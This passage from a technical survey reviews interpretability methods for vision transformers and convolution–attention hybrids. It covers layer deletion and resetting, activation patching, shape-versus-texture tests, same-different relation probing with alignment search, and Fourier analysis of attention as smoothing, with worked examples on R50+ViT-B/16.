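In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) ran deletion tests on a plain ViT and three networks with several stages (a ResNet and two transformers, PiT and Swin, whose grids shrink between stages). They removed one 3 × 3 convolution at a time from the ResNet, and one attention sublayer or one MLP at a time from the transformers.

The damage rose and fell once per stage. In the ResNet, removing a convolution did more damage at the start of a stage than at the end, and more in early stages than in late ones. In Swin, removing an MLP did damage at the start of a stage, while removing an attention sublayer did serious damage at the end. Park and Kim conclude that a multi-stage network behaves like small networks joined end to end.

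Their other measurements suggest why attention might matter there. Convolutions and MLPs generally increased the variation between positions in the grid, while attention averaged it out. In the ResNet, this variation peaked at the end of each stage. Attention at that point might help by reducing the variation just before the grid shrinks, which would explain the damage without assuming that attention processes objects or relations. The explanation is incomplete, though, because attention did not reduce the variation at the end of Swin's third stage.

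None of these networks mixes convolution with attention, so the result gives only a prediction for hybrids, although Park and Kim used it to design one, AlterNet. In CoAtNet, the last attention sublayer of each transformer stage should matter most. The prediction for R50+ViT-B/16 is less clear. If its twelve blocks count as one long stage, attention should matter most in the last few, but the earlier deletion study found that no single attention sublayer after the first block mattered much. Model size may explain the difference, since Park and Kim mainly tested small transformers, which are more sensitive to deletion.

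### Resetting a layer's weights

Resetting keeps a layer in place but discards what it learned. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset layers either to their weights from before training or to new random weights, then tested the network without further training. They call a layer "ambient" if accuracy barely changes and "critical" otherwise.

The critical layers were near the input in VGG but spread across the stages in ResNets. Resetting one residual unit to its initial weights raised the ImageNet error by an average of 3.8 percentage points in a ResNet-50 and 0.7 in a ResNet-152. These averages exclude the first unit of each stage.

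Resetting several units together usually did serious damage, even when resetting each one alone did not. The choice of units also mattered, since resetting every other unit did much less damage than resetting all the ambient ones.

This is a problem for the earlier plan's test of object parts, which randomises blocks 5–8 together. The score for parts might fall because four random blocks add noise to the residual stream, regardless of what the trained blocks did. Deleting the same four blocks is a useful comparison because it adds nothing to the stream.

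*Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applies resetting to Conformer, a speech recognition hybrid different from the vision network of the same name. Larger versions had more ambient layers. A version with group normalisation tolerated resetting better than one with batch normalisation, which relies on statistics stored during training. The convolutional part of R50+ViT-B/16 uses group normalisation, so it may tolerate resetting better than a standard ResNet does.

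### Averaging out an attention head

Researchers can also remove a single attention head by setting its output to zero, but this takes away more than information about the image. Suppose that one number in the head's output varies between 4 and 6 across images, with an average of 5. Later layers have learned to expect a value near 5, so a zero disrupts them even if the variation was useless. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average:

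hᵢ ← average of hᵢ over many images

where hᵢ is the head's output for token i. Later layers still receive the usual 5 but lose the variation between 4 and 6. Because each token position has its own average, anything the head adds at that position for every image also survives.

A gentler option is to limit where heads can attend. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* blocked attention between image tokens more than a certain distance apart, but left the class token's attention unrestricted. Accuracy fell gradually as this distance shrank. Blocking the same number of token pairs at random, as a control, usually reduced accuracy much more. These ViTs therefore depended more on nearby pairs than on distant ones. The main exception was a large ViT trained only on ImageNet, the kind of network in which Raghu and colleagues found no local heads in the early layers.

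The researchers then took a ViT-B/16 and prevented image tokens from attending to one another in some of its blocks. Accuracy fell significantly when they did this in the first blocks but relatively little when they did it in the last ones. Classification apparently depends little on passing information between image tokens in the last blocks, as long as the class token can still read the image tokens.

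### Retraining without a part

Deleting or resetting a part shows whether a finished network depends on it. Training a new network without the part shows whether the task requires it, because the other layers can learn to take over its work. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNets with every unit except the first in each stage either frozen at random weights or missing altogether. These were the ImageNet error rates:

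| Network | Trained normally | Units frozen | Units missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The errors are all high, partly because the main experiments left out batch normalisation and weight decay. With both included, the normal ResNet-50 had an error of 25.0%. The last column is the same in every row because removing the units reduces all three networks to the same four units. Frozen random units gave a lower error than no units in the two deeper networks but a higher error in ResNet-50, so using a random layer is not equivalent to removing the layer.

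Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without skip connections in one block, so all information had to pass through that block's attention and MLP. This split the CKA map at that block, and performance dropped by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. Removing the connections from an already trained network would probably do far more damage, because its later layers were trained to use the information those connections carry.

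Their comparison of vector lengths in normal networks, mentioned under attention distance, used the ratio

‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖

where z is the vector on the skip path and f(z) is what the sublayer adds. If the ratio is 10, the addition is a tenth as long as the vector it joins. The class token's large changes in the second half of the ViT came mostly from MLPs, which attention maps don't show. The ratios were much higher in a ViT than in a ResNet-50 at all depths.

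If the same holds in R50+ViT-B/16, its residual units change their input more than its transformer blocks do. However, the ratio measures length rather than importance, since a short addition can determine the predicted class if it points in a direction that the classifier relies on.

### Copying activations from another image

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations for one image with those from another. Researchers run the network on a source image and save the activations at one layer. They then run it on a target image, replace some of the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and let the later layers run as usual. If the output switches to the answer for the source image, the output depends on something that differs between the saved activations and the ones they replaced.

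*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applies this method to a ViT trained to count objects, using pairs of images, such as one with two objects and one with a single object. In the middle layers, patching tokens that covered objects transferred some information about the total count, even when the patch left the apparent number of objects unchanged. A token over one object can therefore contain information about the whole image.

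Tartaglini and colleagues used patching to see where the vision encoders of their three models hold the information needed to read a chart. Their 768 plots contained 1 to 16 points each. The models had to count the points, locate one, measure a distance, or find the highest value, lowest value or average position. For pairs of plots, the researchers copied the tokens covering the points from one run into the other and counted how often the answer switched to the one expected for the source plot. They repeated this with all the other tokens and with the whole layer.

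At layer 0, patching the tokens over the points worked every time, on all five tasks and in all three models. This confirms that the method works but reveals little about the encoder, because patching before any attention is equivalent to editing the image. In deeper layers, those tokens mattered less relative to the whole layer, while the other tokens mattered about as much as before or more. Patching the whole layer consistently worked better than patching either group of tokens alone, so both groups held information that mattered.

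These encoders are pure ViTs, so the result is only indirect evidence about hybrids. It also doesn't show that the information became higher-level as it spread, because a point's position could reach other tokens and still be encoded only as a position.

When information is spread across many tokens, it is important to patch the right ones. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching only the last token, a common method in language models, fails in vision-language models for this reason. In nine models, patching all the text tokens changed 0–2% of answers, while patching the image tokens reproduced most of the effect of patching everything.

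### A patching test on the example network

Suppose R50+ViT-B/16 classifies the garden photograph as "tennis ball", but gives a different answer when the ball is grey. To find where the colour matters, one could render 200 pairs of scenes that differ only in the colour of the ball, keeping only pairs in which the answer changes in this way. The network processes the yellow version, with the tokens over the ball replaced by those from the grey version. The score is

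flip share = pairs no longer classified as "tennis ball" / 200

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses a similar score, in which 0.33 means that a patch flips the top answer in 33% of examples.

The control patch copies the same tokens' activations from another yellow version with slightly different lighting. Because the colour stays the same, any flips must come from the lighting or from the patching itself.

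| Where the patch is applied (invented numbers) | Ball tokens from grey version | Ball tokens from other yellow version (control) | Class token from grey version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 82% | 2% | 0% |
| After block 4 | 61% | 4% | 5% |
| After block 8 | 27% | 4% | 46% |
| After block 11 | 4% | 1% | 93% |
| After block 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

After block 4, the grey ball tokens flip 57 percentage points more answers than the control. With 200 pairs, the margin of error on the 61% is about 7 points.

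Some patching results are known in advance, so they can reveal errors in the code. The class token is the same for every image before block 1, so patching it there can't change the answer. The classifier uses only the class token from the output of block 12, so patching the image tokens there has no effect, and patching the class token there always gives the grey version's answer.

Only 82% of answers flip in the first row because the hybrid's convolutions have already spread the ball's colour into surrounding tokens, which still come from the yellow version. If every token that overlaps the ball were replaced before block 1 in a pure ViT, the effect would be the same as recolouring the ball, and every answer would flip.

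By block 8, the class token influences the answer more than the ball tokens do. It may represent yellow, or it may already represent "tennis ball", which the network computed from the colour in an earlier block. Testing pairs that differ in shape, probing the class token, or searching for a few directions that carry only colour would help to distinguish these possibilities.

Patching in the other direction is also worthwhile. Copying grey tokens into the yellow version tests whether the network needs the colour at that point to answer "tennis ball", while copying yellow tokens into the grey version tests whether the colour there is enough to produce that answer.

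### Unnatural activations

An intervention can disrupt a network simply by giving later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. Veit and colleagues expected VGG to fail for this reason when they deleted a layer. A large drop in accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of what the deleted layer did.

Mean ablation and patches from closely matched images keep the activations more natural. A patched run can still contain combinations that no image would produce, such as grey ball tokens surrounded by traces of yellow. The control patch shows roughly how much damage such mismatches do. Checking that the activations in the next few blocks have normal lengths also helps.

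In the convolutional part of this hybrid, a patch over the ball also slightly changes the activations everywhere else, because group normalisation uses statistics from the whole grid.

### Later layers that compensate

A network's output may stay the same after part of it is removed or replaced because later layers compensate for the change. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) tests how long a replacement's effect lasts in a ViT. The researchers replaced the activation along a single direction linked to depth (distance from the camera). When they did this at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. When they did it at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. They conclude that later blocks partly overwrite this direction and recompute depth from the rest of the vector.

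One remedy is to measure the effect soon after the patch as well as at the output. Another is to patch several neighbouring layers at once. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares patching single layers with patching groups of three and finds the same pattern, so patching single layers probably missed little there.

A third option is to hold the later blocks' additions at their values from the unpatched run, so that the patch can't change them. In R50+ViT-B/16 this works only for patches to the class token, because image tokens can affect the classifier only through later attention.

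### Copies on the skip path

Suppose the residual stream carries a colour signal of strength 10 into block 5, and block 5 adds 1 more. Replacing only what the block adds leaves 10 of the 11 in place, so the network's output probably won't change. Patching the stream after the block replaces all 11. The first patch tests whether the output depends on what block 5 adds, and the second tests whether it depends on colour at that depth. Doing both avoids mistaking a small contribution from the block for a lack of reliance on colour.

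Other hybrids keep copies of the same information in different places. MobileViT's repeating unit concatenates its input with the output of its transformer blocks, so patching only that output leaves the input unchanged. Conformer has two branches that exchange information, so a patch at a given depth has to cover the activations in both.

### Convolutional maps without clean borders

An object is harder to isolate in the convolutional stages because its influence extends well beyond its outline. After stage 1, a ball 48 pixels wide in the middle of the image covers 12 positions across the grid, but the theoretical receptive fields allow it to affect about 21. After stage 2, it covers 6 and can affect about 17. After stage 3, it covers 3 and can affect all 14. The noticeable influence is narrower, but a patch that follows the ball's outline will still miss some of it.

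The two images in a matched pair are identical except for the ball, so subtracting one set of activations from the other shows where the ball affects them. One can patch the positions with the largest differences first, then add more until the share of flipped answers levels off. The number of positions needed shows how widely the network has spread the information. Patching the entire map isn't informative, because the later layers then compute exactly what they did for the grey version and every answer flips.

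Partial patches are also difficult to compare between the convolutional and transformer parts. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that ResNet-50 lost a lot of accuracy when researchers dropped some of the internal features in its early layers, while a large ViT was robust to losing 25% of the features entering a block. The paper warns that comparing these numbers means little because the architectures are so different. The same problem arises within a hybrid, so each patch needs a control of the same size at the same depth.

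## Do early blocks encode shape and late blocks relations?

*LSA-PAST* describes the middle blocks as assembling shape and the last blocks as relating objects to each other. Most experiments on shape test whether it determines a network's answer, so they reveal little about which blocks encode it. One detailed study traces relations through a network block by block, using probes and interventions. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pure convolutional networks and pure transformers.

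### Cue-conflict images

A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used such images to test whether networks classify objects by shape or by texture. They defined shape as the contours that describe an object's form, and texture as a region with the same statistics throughout. They used style transfer to combine 160 photographs of objects with 48 of textures, producing 1,280 images in 16 categories.

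The score ignores answers that match neither property:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% and a ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. Three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. It scored 81%, so a convolutional architecture doesn't prevent a network from relying on shape.

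Classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs may not require shape. The correct label was among the top five predictions of a BagNet with a receptive field only 9 pixels wide for 70.0% of these photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested it on the repainted photographs, this figure fell to 10.0%.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) summarises the work that followed. Hermann and colleagues traced texture bias mainly to the training objective and data augmentation, and less to architecture. Other studies, including one by Islam and colleagues, found shape information in deeper layers that the networks did not consistently use to classify.

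### Decoding shape and relying on it

One can test where shape is decodable by training two probes at each recording point, one for the shape's category and one for the texture's. Each object photograph appears in about eight of the 1,280 images, so the test images should be made from photographs that were not used in training. Otherwise the shape probe could succeed by recognising a particular cat.

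Suppose the shape probe is 75% accurate at the end of the ResNet-50 and the texture probe 90% (invented numbers). The network would then encode the shape in most images, even though 78% of its answers that match either shape or texture match the texture. Patching in activations from an image with the same texture but a different shape would show the depth at which shape affects the answer.

### What the shape score measures

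Style transfer applies texture to the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly as the background gradually changed from white to its original texture. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), masking the background raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. The shape score therefore depends heavily on how much of the picture the texture fills.

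Burgert and colleagues avoided the conflict by removing one property at a time from ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy after a smoothing filter reduced texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also disrupts local shape, it kept 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe and 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias.

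The comparison isn't quite fair to texture. By their measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture (0.52, where 1 means unchanged), while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape structure (0.18). Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because Geirhos and colleagues count a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Both studies suggest that an ordinary ResNet-50 relies heavily on small-scale structure, whether it is called shape or texture.

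Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that, because shape bias is a ratio, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. They made separate images of pure shapes and pure textures, and measured where the correct label came in the network's ranking of all its classes. Their score is the average of 1/rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 4 give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 ≈ 0.58.

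On this measure, the hybrid CMT, which combines local convolution with global attention, was more sensitive to shape than a plain ViT. The windowed transformer Swin was too, so the advantage may come from combining local information before global information, with or without convolution. This is direct evidence about shape in a hybrid, but it describes the whole network's output, so it doesn't show which layers extract the shape.

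### Two tasks that require a comparison

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024) follows one relation, sameness, through the blocks of pure ViTs. In the simpler task, discrimination, each image contains two objects, and the correct answer is "same" if they match in both shape and colour and "different" otherwise.

In the second task, relational match-to-sample, the network receives two pairs of objects. It has to classify each pair as matching or not, then compare the two results. The answer is "same" if both pairs match, as with two red stars in one and two blue circles in the other, or if neither pair matches. If only one pair matches, the answer is "different".

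The objects combined 16 shapes with 16 colours, giving 256 possibilities. The colours varied slightly between pixels and between images, so networks couldn't succeed by comparing single pixels. For ViTs with 16-pixel patches, each object was about 28 pixels wide and lay inside a square of four patches. Four known tokens therefore started out with information about only that object, a condition the later interventions depend on.

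Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned Base-size ViTs on 6,400 images per task, half of them "same", and tested them on another 6,400. The table shows test accuracy (chance is 50%) and whether attention moved from local to global.

| Pre-training | Pre-training images | Discrimination | Match-to-sample | Two stages of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | 99.3% | 98.3% | Clear |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 99.5% | 98.2% | Fairly clear |
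| ImageNet labels | 14.2 million | 97.5% | 89.3% | Loose |
| MAE (filling in hidden patches) | 1.28 million | 98.0% | 93.4% | None |
| DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) | 1.28 million | 95.6% | 87.7% | None |
| None | 0 | 80.5% | 50.1% | None |

### Counting attention by object

To classify a head as local or global, Lepori and colleagues measured the share of attention that each object's tokens gave to tokens outside that object, leaving out the class token. They took the larger of the two objects' shares in each image and averaged it over 1,000 images to get the head's score. For example, if one object's tokens give 20% of their attention to outside tokens and the other's give 35%, the value for that image is 0.35. Scores near 0 are local and scores near 1 are global. A head that compares two neighbouring objects therefore counts as global, even though its attention distance is short.

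The first half of the CLIP model had mostly local attention heads and the second half mostly global ones. The layer numbers here follow Lepori and colleagues, who count from 0, so layer 5 is the sixth block. In both discrimination and match-to-sample, attention within an object peaked at layer 3. In discrimination, attention between the two objects peaked at layer 6. In match-to-sample, attention between the members of a pair peaked at layer 5, and attention between pairs peaked after that. A person might work through the task in the same order. After layer 6, nearly all the attention that left the object tokens went to the background, where the network may have been storing results.

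Each of these curves shows only the strongest of the twelve heads in a layer, so a peak can come from a single head. A model can also show this pattern and still fail at the comparison. On 1,024 photorealistic images of objects on a table, the CLIP model was 93.9% accurate without further training, while the DINOv2 model showed two similar stages of attention but scored only 48.0%, about chance.

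### Swapping only the shape or only the colour

Patching a whole token replaces all the information in it. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, tries to find the part of the token's vector that carries one property, so that researchers can replace only that part.

The search starts from a hypothesis about how the network solves the task. For discrimination, the hypothesis was that the network extracts each object's shape and colour, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" if both match. The search then has four steps.

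1. Take a base image with, for example, an orange cross and a brown cross, and a source image that contains a brown object. The correct answer for the base image is "different".
2. Rotate the vectors for the orange cross and for the brown source object, so that a property spread over many of the 768 numbers can line up with a few of them.
3. Copy the selected numbers from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
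4. Keep the network frozen and adjust the rotation and the selection until it gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts, which here is "same".

If h is a token's vector, R the rotation and m a list of zeros and ones that selects which numbers to copy, the new vector is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ⊙ R h_base + m ⊙ R h_source]

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If the rotated vectors are (3, 1) and (5, 2) and m is (0, 1), the result before rotating back is (3, 2). Researchers repeat the search for each property and layer, then test the result on new images.

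In CLIP's early layers, shape and colour lay in separate sets of directions. Lepori and colleagues could swap an object's shape or colour without affecting the other, and the network's answer changed to match. From layer 5 on, these swaps succeeded no more often than chance.

The object's tokens may still have contained shape information in the later layers, even though changing them there failed. Other tokens may already have received that information, so the change came too late. Shape was also usable in the early layers alongside colour, which doesn't fit well with the claim that early blocks extract colour while middle blocks assemble shape. However, a flat outline 28 pixels wide may be much easier to extract than the shape of a dog in a photograph.

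Lepori and colleagues also replaced the shape or colour parts of both objects' representations with vectors that no object had produced. The comparison worked best when the new vector was the sum of two vectors from actual objects, and somewhat less well when it was their average. It rarely worked when they drew each number in the vector separately from its usual range, and never worked on random noise. So the network had learned more than a list of matching objects, but it couldn't compare arbitrary vectors.

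### When "same" is readable but no longer matters

In match-to-sample, the network has to classify each pair before it can compare the classifications. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to decode this classification from the pair's tokens. In the CLIP model, probe accuracy peaked around layer 5 and stayed high through the remaining layers.

The probe also supplies a direction for "same" and one for "different". To turn a matching pair into a non-matching one, Lepori and colleagues added the second direction to the pair's tokens:

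h′ = h + d_different

They then checked whether the network's final answer changed as if the objects in the pair no longer matched. At layer 5 it reliably did. In deeper layers the success rate fell sharply, although the probe stayed as accurate. As a control, they added the direction for the judgement the pair already had, which had little effect at any layer.

The intervention suggests that the network reads the judgement from the object tokens around layer 5, and that the relational information in those tokens at later layers is a leftover copy. Attention between members of a pair peaked at the same layer, which supports this interpretation. A probe alone would have suggested that layers 5 to 11 all hold the relation in the same way.

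The failure in deeper layers could also arise because the vectors in the residual stream grow with depth, which would make adding a direction of similar length less effective. Lepori and colleagues tried half and double the strength in the DINO and ImageNet models, and neither helped much. Repeating this in the deeper layers of the CLIP model, with a wider range of strengths, would help test this explanation. Replacing the "same" component with its typical value for "different" pairs would be better still, since the size of the change would then suit each layer.

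Even if the result holds, it puts the comparison at the sixth of twelve blocks, earlier than the blocks *LSA-PAST* assigns to relations (9–12). The depth also varies between models. In the DINOv2 model, attention between members of a pair peaked at layer 8 in match-to-sample, and attention between pairs peaked in the last layer.

### Networks without two stages

In the DINO and MAE models, local and global heads were mixed throughout, alignment search separated shape and colour less cleanly, and adding the "same" and "different" directions worked much less well. Yet the MAE model was 98.0% accurate on discrimination and 93.4% on match-to-sample, better on both than the ImageNet model, which had two loose stages. A model therefore does not need two clear stages to be highly accurate on familiar kinds of image.

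Separable representations of shape and colour may matter more for generalisation. When Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned networks on only 32 of the 256 combinations of shape and colour, those whose representations were more separable did better on new combinations and on entirely new shapes and colours. This is a correlation across a handful of models that also differ in their pre-training.

A more direct test was to train ViTs from scratch with extra loss terms that encourage each stage. The first term trained one half of each token at layer 3 to predict shape and the other half to predict colour. The second encouraged attention within objects in layers 3–5, between members of a pair in layers 6–7 and, for match-to-sample, between pairs in layers 8–9. These networks, too, were trained on only 32 combinations.

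| Extra training signal | Discrimination, test | Match-to-sample, test | Match-to-sample, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | not reported | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either signal was enough for the simple task, but match-to-sample needed both. A more detailed breakdown gives 91.4% instead of 94.1% for what appears to be the same combination, so small differences in these results may mean little.

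Separating shape and colour and encouraging attention within pairs was enough to reach 85.6% accuracy. Accuracy was only 49.9% with every signal except the one for attention within pairs, whereas leaving out the signal for attention within objects lowered accuracy by only a few points, to 87.7%. The experiment is good evidence that separate properties and a direct comparison help a ViT learn this task from few images, but weaker evidence about the CLIP model, which might have learned the task some other way.

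### How far to trust alignment search

Alignment search could succeed by finding directions that change the answer even though the network doesn't normally use them. This is possible because rotating 768 numbers involves 294,528 adjustable angles (768 × 767 / 2), and the search had only about 2,000 training pairs to constrain them. Makelov and colleagues raised a similar concern in 2023, and Wu and colleagues published a reply.

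As precautions, Lepori and colleagues applied the search to the residual stream, as current advice recommends, and tested it on images it had not used. In discrimination, the source and base images had the same correct answer, so copying the answer couldn't produce the required change. While training the search, they also shuffled the source object's four tokens, so the top-right token might receive what had been in the bottom-left one. The search could therefore succeed only if every token contained information about the whole object.

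In a control that copied the selected numbers from the wrong object in the source image, the success rate did not rise above chance. The search for a working set of directions failed in the later layers and gave weaker results in other models.

The precautions were weaker in match-to-sample. The source image had the opposite overall answer in about half the cases, so copying the answer would sometimes have worked. Lepori and colleagues suggest that this is why success on this task stayed around 50% in deeper layers. The early-layer result is more convincing for discrimination than for match-to-sample.

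All of these models were pure transformers fine-tuned for the task, so the stages may partly result from the fine-tuning. Most of the images showed small objects on a white background. Sameness is also only one relation, and a network might process relations such as "in front of" or "holding" at other depths.

### A parallel in vision-language models

There seems to be no direct replication of the same-different study yet. In the closest recent work, *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on a related task. The model sees two sample images with the same made-up name and chooses which of two other images the name also applies to. One of these repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with new objects, while the other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern.

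In the early layers of the 4B and 9B Qwen3.5 models, the activations for the samples were more similar to those for the candidate with the same objects, while in later layers they were more similar to those for the candidate with the same pattern. The change came at about 45% of the depth in the 4B model and about 30% in the 9B model. In the smallest model, 0.8B, the activations were more similar to those for the same-object candidate at every layer, and the model's choices were at chance.

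Minegishi and colleagues also patched individual attention heads. The head with the strongest effect in favour of the pattern was in layer 28 of the 30-layer Gemma-4-26B, and between 51% and 87% of the way through five other models. However, the patched activations came from a run in which the two candidates had swapped places, so a head that carried only the letter of the answer would have had the same effect. This is a particular concern for the Gemma head because it is so close to the output.

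Setting the three strongest of these heads to zero in Gemma-4-26B reduced how often it chose the pattern from 100% to 50% when it answered directly. When it reasoned in words first, it still chose the pattern every time, so it had another way to reach the answer. These heads are in the language part of the model, which receives the images only after a vision encoder has processed them. The result supports a general order from objects to relations, but it can't show which blocks of a vision network encode each.

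### Adapting the test to a hybrid

In R50+ViT-B/16, the four tokens over an object may already contain information about the other object, because the convolutions have wide receptive fields. The convolutions might compare the two objects before any attention layer, in which case the attention scores would not reflect the comparison.

It is therefore necessary to measure how much the objects mix before block 1. Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, trained linear probes to identify one object in a photograph from the tokens over another. Their measure of mixing is

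accuracy from the other object's tokens / accuracy from the object's own tokens

If the two accuracies are 72% and 90%, the ratio is 0.8. A probe that chooses between two categories is right half the time by guessing, so the lowest ratio to expect, with no mixing, is about 0.56 (50% divided by 90%). Khajuria and colleagues also made every combination of objects equally common.

All the ViT encoders tested had more mixing than a CLIP model with a convolutional ResNet, so a wide theoretical receptive field doesn't necessarily produce much mixing in practice. For R50+ViT-B/16, one would measure the ratio after each convolutional stage and transformer block, at several distances between the objects.

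A second probe can test whether the convolutions have also compared the objects. Suppose each object is yellow or blue, all four combinations are equally common, and a linear probe on both sets of tokens is trained to classify whether the colors match. If no token mixes the two objects, the probe can only add a score from the first object to a score from the second. The scores for the two matching pairs then have the same total as the scores for the two mismatched pairs. If both matching pairs score above zero, at least one mismatched pair must too, so the probe gets at least one of the four combinations wrong. An accuracy clearly above 75% before block 1 would therefore show that the convolutions had already combined information from both objects.

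Alignment search, like ordinary patching, would have to cover more than the object's own tokens, so the objects should be far enough apart that the swapped areas don't overlap. If the swap still fails, adding a "same" or "different" direction before block 1 would test whether the network has already compared the objects and relies on the result.

A hybrid with a narrow receptive field would make the results easier to interpret. With BagNet-33 as the convolutional part, information from objects far enough apart couldn't mix before the first attention block, provided that the normalisation doesn't use statistics from the whole image. If the "same" direction first worked in block 3 of that hybrid but before block 1 of R50+ViT-B/16, the wider convolutions in R50+ViT-B/16 would probably be making the comparison. Fine-tuning can teach the convolutions to compare objects, so the experiment would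 be worth repeating with the convolutional weights frozen.

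## Convolutions first, attention later: the evidence from hybrids

Most hybrids apply convolution before attention. Designers often justify this order by saying that convolution suits local, low-level patterns and attention suits objects and relations. As evidence, they mostly cite measurements of how each operation changes a grid of activations, or experiments in which one order of layers was more accurate than another. These results are informative, but they don't directly measure what level of information a layer holds.

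### Measuring fine detail in a layer

Park and Kim measured how much fine spatial detail the activations contain at each depth. They treated each channel's grid as a small picture and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. The component with frequency 0 is constant across the grid, while the one with frequency π alternates between neighbouring positions. Their measure compares the strengths, or amplitudes, of the two:

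Δ log amplitude = log(amplitude at π) − log(amplitude at 0)

A lower value means less fine detail relative to the overall level. Comparing the value before and after a sublayer shows the sublayer's effect.

Suppose a row of four positions has activations of 6, 2, 6 and 2. The amplitude at frequency 0 is their sum, 16. The amplitude at frequency π is their sum with alternating signs, 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The table shows what two invented operations do to this row if its ends count as neighbours.

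| Operation | Output | Amplitude at 0 | Amplitude at π | Δ log amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 2, 6, 2 | 16 | 8 | −0.69 |
| Attention with weight 0.4 on the position itself and 0.2 on each of the others | 4.4, 3.6, 4.4, 3.6 | 16 | 1.6 | −2.30 |
| Convolution with the filter −0.5, 2, −0.5 | 10, −2, 10, −2 | 16 | 24 | 0.41 |

The attention step averages the positions, which makes them more alike, while this filter exaggerates the differences between neighbours. Both results depend on the weights. A filter with three equal positive weights would blur the row, and attention would leave it almost unchanged if each position attended only to positions with the same value. What the operations do in a trained network therefore has to be measured.

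### What attention and convolution did in trained networks

In a pure ViT, attention sublayers almost always lowered the measure and MLPs raised it. PiT and Swin generally behaved the same way, while the ResNet amplified fine detail. Park and Kim summarise this by calling attention a low-pass filter, which lets slow variation through and damps fast variation, and convolution a high-pass filter.

The exception was the earliest part of the ViT, where attention raised the measure, as convolution does. Park and Kim suggest that this could support hybrids with convolution in the early stages and attention in the late ones. Their argument is sensible because convolution can have the same effect with less computation. It also fits the finding that ViTs have local attention heads in their first blocks and a hybrid has fewer of them.

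However, none of the networks in this analysis was a hybrid. R50+ViT-B/16 would allow a simple test. If its ResNet already does the sharpening, attention should lower the measure from block 1 onwards. If attention in block 1 still raises it, block 1 may be an exception more because it is the first attention layer than because it receives raw pixels.

### Does attention have to smooth?

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gave a theory of this effect at about the same time. Because a token's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, each output is a weighted average of all the tokens. The paper proves that averaging repeatedly in this way shrinks the differences between tokens towards zero. In the example above, each position starts 2 away from the mean of 4. One attention step reduces the distance to 0.4, a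 second to 0.08 and a third to 0.016.

They also derived a limit on how much variation can remain after one attention head:

variation after ≤ √(n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1)) · ‖W_V‖ · variation before

Here n is the number of tokens, α is the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, and ‖W_V‖ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. With 196 tokens and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7, so the formula guarantees smoothing only if ‖W_V‖ is below about 0.37. The limit is also loose. If all the scores are 0, every token receives the same average and no variation is left, but the limit is still the original variation times ‖W_V‖.

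When a transformer block's skip connection is included, the multiplier in the upper limit on variation rises above 1, so the theory no longer guarantees that variation shrinks. Wang and colleagues still argue that fine detail becomes diluted as a ViT gets deeper. They added a learned factor that lets each head amplify the part of its attention that isn't plain averaging, and accuracy rose by up to 1.1% in DeiT and 0.5% in Swin. These small gains suggest that smoothing does some harm in ordinary networks.

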